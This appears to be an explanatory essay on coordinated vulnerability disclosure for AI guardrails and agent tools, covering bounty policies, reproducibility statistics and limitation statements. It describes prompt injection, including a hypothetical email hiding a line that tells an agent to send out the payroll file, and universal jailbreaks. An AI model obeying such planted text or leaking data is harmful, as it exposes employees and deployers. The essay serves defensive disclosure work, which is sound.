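# Vulnerability disclosure for AI guardrails and the tools AI agents use

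## What guardrails and agent tools are, and how software flaws are reported

A guardrail is software, or a piece of model training, meant to stop an AI system from accepting, producing or doing something harmful. Companies use guardrails to keep chatbots and other AI products from helping with weapons, fraud or break-ins, but all guardrails sometimes fail. A bypass is an input that gets a guardrail to let through something it should have stopped. Vulnerability disclosure is an older practice from software security, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it to the people who can fix it before the public is told. Researchers and AI developers now apply this practice to bypasses and to the ordinary software that AI systems use to open files, browse the web or make payments. It works well for the ordinary software but needs a good deal of adjustment for bypasses.

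### Where the guardrails sit

Some guardrails are part of the model. In refusal training, developers train the model on examples until it declines harmful requests. In unlearning, they try to remove dangerous knowledge from it. Other guardrails, such as classifiers, are outside the model. A classifier is a separate program that scores how likely a user's request or the model's answer is to be harmful, and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) repeats the warning that none of these guardrails is foolproof.

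A permission check, by contrast, is ordinary code that decides whether a particular action may go ahead. It can control which folders the system may open, whom it may email and when a person must approve first. Permission checks matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools. Agent tools are the software built for agents to call, including tool servers, plug-ins and the libraries that connect them. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in 2024 for connecting AI models to tools and data.

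Suppose a user asks an agent to open this morning's email from a supplier and save the invoice in the accounts folder. An input classifier scores the request and lets it pass. The model receives the request, the developer's instructions and a description of the available tools, and produces a short structured text that names the email tool and the message to fetch. A language model can only produce text, so a program around it reads that text, checks permissions and calls the tool. The email tool returns the message, and the program adds its text to the end of the model's prompt. The model then produces a call to the file tool, with a file name and the contents to save. The tool writes the file, the model drafts a reply, and an output classifier scans the reply before it reaches the user.

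Now suppose the email carries a hidden line telling the agent to find the payroll file and send a copy to an outside address. This is prompt injection: instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which a third party has planted to redirect it. The guardrails have little to go on. The user asked for nothing harmful, and opening a file is the agent's ordinary work. A permission check would stop the theft only if someone had thought to put payroll, or outside addresses, off limits. (When the person using the model makes the bypass, the word is jailbreak, and a jailbreak is universal if one technique works across a wide range of harmful requests.)

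In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains why the hidden line can work. In SQL injection, a classic attack on websites, text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation between data and commands. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to give it less weight, but the model still has no built-in separation, and David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed. He recommends limiting the damage, and endorses the rule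 that while a model processes material from some party, it should have only that party's privileges, so an agent reading mail from strangers would have no access to payroll.

The same theft could also result from an ordinary programming mistake in an identifiable line of code. For example, the file tool might check that every request stays inside the accounts folder, but the check might miss one way of writing a file's location. The tool would then return files from anywhere on the machine.

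### Reporting an ordinary coding error

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled vulnerability reports for decades. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines vulnerabilities as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after a fix or an agreed time. For the file tool, the process would run roughly as follows.

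1. **Report.** The researcher who found the loose check writes privately to the tool's maintainer, naming the affected version and the steps that expose the flaw. Ideally the maintainer has a disclosure programme, a published channel and set of rules for such reports. A programme that pays for valid reports is a bug bounty. Some also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who test in good faith within the rules.
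2. **Acknowledgement.** The maintainer confirms receipt, and the two sides agree on an embargo, the period during which they keep the flaw from the public.
3. **Reproduction.** The maintainer follows the steps on a clean copy of the tool. Either the forbidden file comes back or it doesn't. If it does, the maintainer decides how urgent the repair is compared with other work.
4. **Fix.** The maintainer rewrites the check, and the researcher confirms that the old steps no longer work.
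5. **CVE identifier.** The flaw receives a public catalogue number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Organisations with authority from the CVE programme assign these numbers, CERT/CC among them.
6. **Advisory.** The maintainer drafts a notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and what users should do.
7. **Publication.** The advisory and the repaired version come out together, often with the researcher's own account.

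CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process a little differently, starting with discovery and ending with deployment. Deployment deserves its own phase because the people who run the tool are still exposed until they install the new version, and anyone who has read the advisory knows that older versions are vulnerable. CERT/CC also allows for a coordinator, a third party who steps in when a vendor does not answer or when a flaw affects many vendors.

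### How the embargo came about

The embargo is a compromise that took more than a decade to reach. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread itself from machine to machine, showed how open the early internet was to attack. As Schneier (2000) recounted, the US defence research agency DARPA then funded CERT to coordinate responses. Researchers sent CERT the flaws they found. CERT verified each one, privately alerted the vendor, and published only once a fix existed.

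Schneier listed three complaints about this process: CERT was slow to verify reports, vendors were slow to repair flaws because nothing would be published until they did, and CERT was slow to publish even after the repair. The full disclosure movement grew out of this frustration. Its members posted flaws to open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, founded in 1993. Vendors then rushed to patch the flaws, but attackers read the same lists and used them to write attack programs. Opponents said that publication helped criminals carry out attacks. Supporters replied that criminals had sometimes known of a flaw for months or years before the vendor did, so secrecy mainly kept defenders from learning about it.

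Schneier favored publishing flaws, with conditions. He wanted vendors to have three weeks to a month of warning, and he thought it irresponsible to distribute working attack programs. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that are hard to repair and whose exploitation would do serious harm.

CERT/CC moved to a similar position that autumn. Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that from 9 October the centre would publish every reported flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could change the date for active attacks, for unusually serious or trivial threats, or if a fix required changing an established standard. Cory Cohen, a member of its security team, called this "a middle-of-the-road decision" in an article that Information Security News circulated, and said that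 the centre would not publish exploits. The deadline gave vendors the urgency they had lacked under the old arrangement, while leaving enough time for users to have a fair chance of getting a patch before the flaw was published.

### Where a bypass strains the sequence

In *Securing AI*, a policy brief published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) eight months before ChatGPT appeared, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) asked how far these practices would carry over to machine learning. They named four differences. Patches often fix a flaw only in part, and they cost money or reduce performance. Many systems may be inherently vulnerable because their vendors cannot or will not patch them. Systems that adapt to each user may have flaws unique to one user's copy. Finally, attacks on machine-learning systems were brittle and served more as warnings than as real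 threats.

Some of the CSET brief is now dated, though its discussion of patches has held up much better. Its point about tailored systems fits poorly with a chatbot that millions of people use through one vendor's servers, because the vendor can update the model for everyone at once. Its view that attacks are mostly confined to the laboratory is even more dated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in them.

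A report of a bypass may not be accepted at all, since most large developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. If it is accepted, the next step is to reproduce the bypass, which can be difficult because chatbots usually pick each token partly at random. The same input can draw a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. If a bypass works once in ten tries on average, and each try is independent, a maintainer who tries it ten times has about a 35 percent chance of seeing nothing. The maintainer would need 29 tries to be 95 percent sure of seeing it once, while an attacker can keep trying until it works. A failed reproduction therefore counts for little against a bypass report unless both sides know how many runs it rests on, whereas it would count heavily against a report about the file tool.

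For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a flaw effectively, they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the reporter used it and the reporter's location. Most of the reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

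The next step is the fix, but often there is no faulty line of code to rewrite, because a model's behaviour comes from its training data and not from rules a programmer wrote. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) makes the usual distinction between a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, and a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the vulnerability in place. Most of what a developer can do about a bypass is mitigation. Blocking the exact wording of an attack achieves little because, as David C notes, there are endless ways to rephrase it. In a CSET workshop report, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) doubted that AI vulnerabilities fit neatly with the "patch-to-fix" idea of a flaw. Gilbert + Tobin's *Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you for AI* repeats this doubt for the law firm's clients.

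Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful. They say that a company that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They report that Google, however, believes such repairs take long-term effort across disciplines. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fix. A developer may well be able to block one reported technique quickly, and that is worth doing. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Blocking one of these jailbreaks doesn't repair the guardrail, because the others remain open, so more reports would be useful.

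Mitigations also have side effects. Tightening the file tool's check doesn't affect honest users, because none of them needed to reach the payroll file that way. But a stricter classifier may block legitimate requests. If it wrongly stops 1% of them, it will turn away ten thousand in every million, including some from chemistry teachers and security staff whose questions resemble an attacker's. Similarly, if the email agent's filter threw out every message containing an instruction, it would throw out a colleague's request to forward the minutes. A maintainer can therefore reproduce a bypass and agree that it is serious, but still have reason to hesitate over the available fix.

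The last difficulty is that some techniques work on several vendors' models at once. Software security has long dealt with shared flaws, but these typically lie in a common component whose maintainer can fix it for every product. Rival models may be vulnerable to the same technique even if they share no code, so each developer has to find its own fix while the embargo holds for all of them. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of a report do not pass it on by default, so whoever discovered the flaw has to notify every affected company. In a post summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute still listed how to handle transferable attacks as an open question, though CERT/CC's case-handling system now accepts AI flaw reports too.

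All this makes the compromise of 2000 harder to apply. A deadline works because a vendor under pressure can produce a patch, and users can install it. If only a partial remedy is available, publishing on day 45 may tell attackers about an attack that still works, which is close to the case Schneier wanted to keep quiet. But waiting for a complete fix could mean waiting forever, as under CERT's old policy. CSET suggested that disclosures should include more about mitigations and be written for users as well as vendors, since users would have to make more of the security decisions themselves. One way to do this is through a limitation statement, in which a maker publishes what its guardrail or tool does not protect against.

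Researchers disagree about whether the differences call for separate institutions. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, treats this as an open question. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argue that flaws in machine-learning models warrant a specialised approach. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI and software vulnerabilities are the same in kind even if the systems are not, because attackers take the easiest route available. The paper adds that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that proper controls can make a system secure even if its parts are insecure.

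This second argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to agents. An attacker could combine a bypass with a coding error by planting a line in the supplier's email and relying on the file tool's loose check to reach payroll. The model's developer may not be able to fully stop the planted line from working, but the tool's maintainer can repair the check. The planted line can do much less harm if the tool can't reach payroll.

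## Deciding which failures count as reportable flaws

Suppose a researcher reports the payroll theft to both the maintainer of the file tool and the developer of the model. Each could reasonably reply that the other should deal with it. Both also receive reports of rude answers, wrong dates and chatbots that answered questions they should have refused. Someone has to decide which of these reports describe flaws. AI vendors mostly agree that a failure counts if it exposes another person's data, but they are much less willing to count jailbreaks.

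### Four questions for an incoming report

Vendors word their rules in many ways, but most of their conditions come down to four questions.

1. Whose boundary did the failure cross? A boundary here is any rule about who may see or do what, such as a folder limit, an account login or a developer's ban on help with weapons. If the failure crossed none, it is an ordinary bug or a request for a feature, and it belongs with product feedback. Meta lists this among its main reasons for closing reports as invalid.
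2. Whom could it harm, apart from the person who ran the test? It might be another user, the company that runs the agent, or somebody who has never touched the product. If the answer is nobody, the report can wait.
3. Does it recur? The maintainer repeats the steps in fresh sessions, on the same version of the model, and writes down both the successes and the tries.
4. Who can fix it, or at least limit the damage? If the faulty part belongs to another company, the report should go there. Meta, for example, rejects reports about flaws in Android, even those that affect Facebook users, because it cannot repair Android.

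If a report shows a crossed boundary and a plausible victim, the maintainer should accept it, even if the failure is rare or hard to fix. How often the failure recurs and who can fix it then affect how soon it is worked on and by whom. Many vendors instead accept only failures that they can reproduce reliably and fix cleanly. That rule is easier to defend for a bug bounty, which has to decide whom to pay, than for a whole disclosure programme.

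### Sorting four failures

The file tool's loose check is clearly a reportable flaw, and accepting the report requires no special policy for AI. The flaw breaches a boundary that the employer set, exposes the salaries of people who had no part in the test, and can be reproduced every time. The maintainer can fix it by rewriting the check.

The hidden line in the supplier's email is harder to classify, because it may work on only some runs and the model's developer can't fully stop it. But it crosses the same boundary and harms the same people, so it is a reportable flaw too. Vendors' rules generally support this, and they judge a prompt injection by its effect. The criteria that Google (2023) published for its AI products covered prompt injections that invisibly changed a victim's account. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems gives its top rating, critical, to a prompt injection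 that takes another user's data without that user clicking on anything, and a slightly lower rating if the victim has to click. If the injection only influences the model's output, Microsoft doesn't treat it as a vulnerability but calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately.

A jailbreak in the user's own session crosses a boundary that the developer set but doesn't affect anyone else's account, so whether it counts as a reportable flaw depends mostly on whom it could harm. If the model swore or repeated something that any search engine would find, nobody is worse off and the report is product feedback. If the model gave usable help with a chemical weapon, it could harm people who never used the chatbot, and someone who can judge the content should read the report at once. A rule that sorts reports by technique would treat these two cases alike because both are jailbreaks.

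A false statement by the model, often called a hallucination, usually crosses no boundary. It can still do harm, as when a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a tax return and its user is fined, but nobody bypassed a safeguard and there is rarely a single fix. Reports of such errors belong with product feedback, where the developer can count them and train against them. If an outsider caused the false statement, for example by planting a line in an email that makes the agent give the accounts staff a fraudster's bank details, the failure is a prompt injection with a victim. Google had a category for injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect other users.

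### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (earlier titled *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*), examined how 264 companies treat reports of AI flaws. They took the companies from nine AI product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in a directory of the security contact files that websites publish, on the main bug bounty platforms and on the wider web, then checked the company's own site. They found 168 policies, and 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in theirs. Two of the researchers independently coded 100 sample passages and agreed closely, then one of them coded the rest.

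Researchers found no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind at 96 of 264 vendors (36%), and only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks. Companies that build models did better. About half mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% lacked a channel.

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which makes coding software. Its policy doesn't mention AI flaws, but it has patched one that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code through its agent. Only seven vendors refused AI reports outright. Still, a researcher reading such a policy can't be sure the vendor wants the report. The researcher may also lack legal protection, since only 18% of policies that didn't mention AI had a safe harbour clause, compared with 67% of those that did.

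Piao and colleagues counted how often vendor policies that mention AI list each type of failure as in or out of scope. These are some of their counts.

| Type of failure | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authority | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
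| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are safer to use than the paper's percentages, because the percentages for harmful output and hallucination differ between passages. But the counts are small, with only eleven mentions of jailbreaks, all from the minority of vendors that wrote about AI at all. The written policies also don't show how staff handle reports in practice. Still, the general pattern is fairly clear, since 26 of the 46 exclusions across all types concerned harmful output, jailbreaks or hallucination.

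Piao and colleagues observe that vendors tend to accept a failure described by the security rule it broke, and are more likely to exclude one described by a technique or a later consequence. A researcher could report the payroll theft as prompt injection, which vendors exclude in four of 14 mentions, or as access to data without permission, which they exclude in none. The researcher would do well to begin the report with the payroll file and whose salaries it contained, and describe the hidden line afterwards.

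Vendors exclude the kinds of failures that most often reach the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content. Some of this gap comes from the incident database, which relies heavily on press reports and so probably over-represents visible harms. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems through a separate channel, though they don't ask vendors to bring all of them into scope.

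### The reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company left jailbreaks out of its reward programme. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. Duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. A model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be infeasible. Google still acknowledges that jailbreaks do real damage.

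Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding any kind of AI failure. Several of these reasons overlap with Google's for excluding jailbreaks. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the failure was expected behaviour, five said they could not reproduce it consistently, four considered the risk low and two said they could not patch it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that severe jailbreaks endanger the public, so developers urgently need to hear about them and fix them. Both have some stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Their argument doesn't cover minor jailbreaks, such as one that makes a model swear, and it answers some of the vendors' reasons better than others.

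A jailbreak can be a serious flaw even if it affects only the user's own session. Conventional bug bounties look for harm to the product's users, but in a severe jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the number of affected accounts is zero however bad the result. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), with redacted evidence that the model had given him step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon in his own session. The company's bounty excluded model issues and directed them to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated response from that address.

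Calling a failure expected behaviour runs together what a vendor can predict and what it permits. Every developer expects its model to make factual mistakes, and a user who has been told so has little to report. Developers also expect that someone will get past their refusal training, but they trained the model to refuse because they did not want it to give those answers. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability covers violations of an implicit security policy as well as an explicit one, and a trained refusal to help with weapons is surely at least an implicit policy. (The same answer has also caused disputes over MCP tools.)

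Poor reproducibility makes reports hard to judge in practice. Google describes staff who cannot reproduce a reported failure and do not know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the failure happens only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can fairly ask the researcher for more evidence, such as the model version and the number of runs. But poor reproducibility is a weak reason to reject a report of a severe jailbreak, because an attacker who wants dangerous instructions needs to get them only once.

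The claim that nobody can fix jailbreaks is partly about how bounties work. As of November 2025, OpenAI's security bounty excluded model safety issues because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A bounty that pays per bug needs discrete bugs. Otherwise, the vendor could pay for each rewording of the same jailbreak, and staff would have to judge whether each report was a duplicate.

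A report is still useful, because the developer can block the reported technique, watch for its use, and suspend the accounts that rely on it.

Some vendors have found ways around these problems for the most dangerous cases. OpenAI runs a private programme that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined set of biosafety questions. Because the test is fixed, nobody has to argue afterwards about what counts as success or how much impact a jailbreak has. Participants must accept strict confidentiality terms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has opened an unpaid channel through which anyone can report jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks.

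Google has kept its exclusion. When it launched a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025, it said that rewards were the wrong format for content problems and pointed researchers to its products' feedback functions, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those functions. They received no acknowledgement after using the thumbs-down button, and found no way to describe a jailbreak's method rather than a single bad answer. Google may be right not to pay for individual jailbreaks, but a feedback button is a poor substitute for a channel that someone reads and answers.

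### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It runs alongside the older security bounty, and staff can move a report from one to the other, so a researcher who picks the wrong category loses little. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

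Much of the programme concerns agents. It covers attacker-written text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. It also covers OpenAI's agents taking forbidden actions on the company's own website at scale, and other agent behaviour if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Flaws in connectors and MCP integrations count if an attacker could use them to cause material harm, according to SecurityWeek. Outside the agent category, researchers can report leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account restrictions such as bans.

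OpenAI also requires that the problem lie in the design or implementation of an active product and that there be clear steps to address it, as ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reported. Researchers must use only test accounts they own as the victims in their tests. OpenAI will not pay for suggestions that amount to general product improvements.

The email attack fits this programme best of the four earlier failures. A loose check in one of OpenAI's own connectors could also qualify, but if it gave users access beyond their permissions, it would go to the security bounty. A false statement would probably not qualify because it has no discrete fix. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in the private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons.

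OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw opens a direct path to user harm and has discrete remedies. Read literally, this exception covers few severe jailbreaks, because they mostly endanger people who are not users and seldom have discrete remedies. A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak outside the private campaigns would probably need OpenAI to interpret the exception broadly to receive a reward.

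### What the 50% rule gains and misses

An agent hijack must also reproduce at least 50% of the time. This makes triage, the first sorting of reports, much quicker. If an attack works half the time, a staff member who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 10% of the time, the chance is 41%.

The rule also makes repairs easier to check. If an attack that worked 50% of the time fails five times in a row after a repair, that is good evidence the repair worked, since without it this would happen only 3% of the time. The same result is weak evidence for an attack that worked 10% of the time, which would fail five times in a row 59% of the time without any repair.

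It can be hard to tell from a small number of runs whether an attack meets the 50% threshold. Suppose a researcher reports 11 successes in 20 runs, or 55%. The 95% interval (by Wilson's method), roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 34% to 74%, so the researcher can't tell whether the attack qualifies. With 20 runs, the whole interval lies above 50% only if the attack succeeds at least 15 times. For an attack with a 55% success rate, the researcher would need nearly 400 runs to show that the rate exceeds 50%.

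OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of runs. If staff ran each attack 20 times and accepted it if it succeeded at least ten times, they would accept an attack with a true success rate of 40% about one time in four, and reject one with a true rate of 60% about one time in eight. A researcher whose attack succeeded 11 times in 20 could easily see it succeed only nine times when the vendor tests it, even if neither side made a mistake. When a result is this close, it makes sense for the vendor to run more tests, or to accept the attack if the harm is serious.

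The larger problem with the threshold is that attackers can try repeatedly. If the tries are independent, an attack that works 10% of the time has about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, and it succeeds five times on average. An attacker who wants to steal payroll money from any company can send the same planted email to 50 of them, and so has little reason to mind the low success rate.

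The figure assumes that the tries are independent, which is a strong assumption when they all hit one target. A filter that blocks the email once will probably block identical copies, and a person may notice the repetition. The figure is more realistic for an attack spread over many unrelated companies, though they may share a filter.

The 50% rule also doesn't depend on how much harm an attack does. A hijack that works 60% of the time and sends one embarrassing email would qualify, but one that works 10% of the time and sends out the payroll file would not. A vendor could keep most of the rule's benefits by fast-tracking attacks that meet the 50% threshold and accepting rarer ones if the harm is severe and the researcher supplies enough runs. For instance, ten successes in 100 runs give a confidence interval of about 6% to 17%, which is far below OpenAI's threshold but leaves no real doubt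 that the attack works.

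## Stating what a guardrail does not stop

A vendor may reject a report of a hijack because the attack works only one time in ten, or it may accept the report but only manage to make the attack succeed less often. Either way, the companies that deploy agents need to know about the remaining risk, because they decide what those agents can access. The vendor can tell them in a limitation statement, but a line such as "AI can make mistakes" is too vague to act on.

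### What to put in the statement

Suppose the employer in the payroll example wants a filter for the email agent's incoming mail. Before connecting the agent, its administrator would need the following from the filter's maker.

1. The intended protection, in words that someone could test. "Stops instructions hidden in emails from making the agent send files outside the company" could turn out to be false. "Keeps your agent safe" is too loose to check.
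2. Exclusions, meaning whatever the maker chose not to cover, such as attachments.
3. The test conditions: who attacked the filter, for how long, how many tries they had and whether they could see what it blocked.
4. Misses, as a count with a total, including partial ones.
5. False alarms, counted on mail that resembles the deployer's own.
6. Whatever the maker assumes the deployer will do, such as keeping payroll out of the agent's reach.
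7. The date of the tests and the version that the testers attacked.

It helps both researchers and deployers to distinguish what a guardrail's maker chose not to screen from what the guardrail was meant to stop but missed. A researcher who gets past the filter with an attachment has found nothing new if the maker already lists attachments as unscreened. If the maker never mentioned attachments, its reply that this is expected behaviour will sound like an excuse.

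### Claude Fable 5's four categories

In July 2026, just after restoring access to its suspended Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers do and do not block. Fable 5 is the public version, and Anthropic offers vetted organisations a version of the same model with fewer guardrails, called Mythos 5. The list has four categories, two of which cover "dual use" work that can help both attackers and defenders.

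| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now, until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
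| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, training courses | Allow, and treat any block as a probable false alarm |

Anthropic also lists related topics that these classifiers don't cover, including scams that involve no malware, cheating in games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these. A bank worried about fraud would learn from the list that it needs to ask about a different guardrail.

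The large fraction of blocked low-risk requests comes from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. A wider margin stops more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

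The margin also affects how serious a bypass is. If a jailbreak only unlocks requests in the margin, the help the user gets is probably harmless, and Anthropic calls the jailbreak minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic judged that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June was minor. That judgement depends on where Anthropic drew the line, so it helps that outsiders can now compare a reported bypass with the published categories.

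The list is much less informative about false alarms. "A large fraction" of low-risk requests could mean a fifth or four fifths, and a security firm deciding whether to build on Fable 5 would want to know which. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and outsiders can measure how often this happens. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on attempts to test the model independently, reports rates that vary widely with the workload, up to 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi put the rate at roughly 5% of a person's ordinary queries, based on impression rather than measurement.

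Anthropic warned that the classifiers might change, and it has since changed them. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, lets anyone look for flaws in source code, including hard-to-find ones that Fable 5 was not supposed to look for. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software ships, because attackers are more likely to work from compiled programs. Anthropic has also narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. A deployer who relied on the July list in September would have been wrong about what Fable 5.1 allows.

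A newer version may also be worse in some ways. OpenAI adjusted what GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to their system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Prompt injection figures in system cards

A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives separate prompt injection results for agents that write code, operate a computer or use a browser. Anthropic's earlier cards show how much it matters to report these results separately.

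For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. An accurate report of this model's success rate without extra safeguards could therefore give 0% or 78.6% for 200 attempts, depending on the environment.

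VentureBeat reported that safeguards also lowered the single-attempt attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding environments, from 7.03% to 2.09%. A deployer therefore needs to know whether its own setup includes the safeguards that the developer tested.

The number of attempts is at least as important, and a rate for one attempt is hard to convert into a rate for many. The security firm Gray Swan has tested several Claude models with both single and repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for the oldest of these models, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column below shows the rate expected from the single-attempt figure if all attempts were independent.

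| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Retrying helps attackers a great deal, but less than it would if each attempt succeeded or failed independently. This is probably because attacks keep failing in some scenarios, however often the attacker tries, and soon succeed in others. A developer should publish the success rates for both single and repeated attempts, because some attackers try many companies once and others keep trying the same one.

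Comparing models from different vendors requires even more care. On the same benchmark as Opus 5, the best rival model was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. In December 2026, Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported attack success rates from a newer Gray Swan tracker, ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model. Argon's 2.3% can be fairly ranked against Opus 5's 2.0% only if both models faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts.

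### Why most blocks can be wrong

A guardrail that blocks every request catches every attack, so a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how well models refuse harmful requests with how well they answer harmless ones. But even good scores on both can be misleading if hostile requests are rare.

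A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are hostile. Its classifier detects 99% of hostile requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The classifier blocks 10,980 requests, but only 990 of those blocks (9%) are correct. It also lets ten attacks through. If the company suspended every account after one block, it would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

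The same classifier would look far better in a laboratory test with equal numbers of hostile and legitimate requests, where 99% of its blocks would be correct. If 1% of the service's requests were hostile instead of 0.1%, half of the blocks would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% without changing the hostile share would have almost the same effect. A maker usually can't know how many attacks a deployer will face, so it should publish the two error rates separately and let the deployer calculate what share of blocks would be correct.

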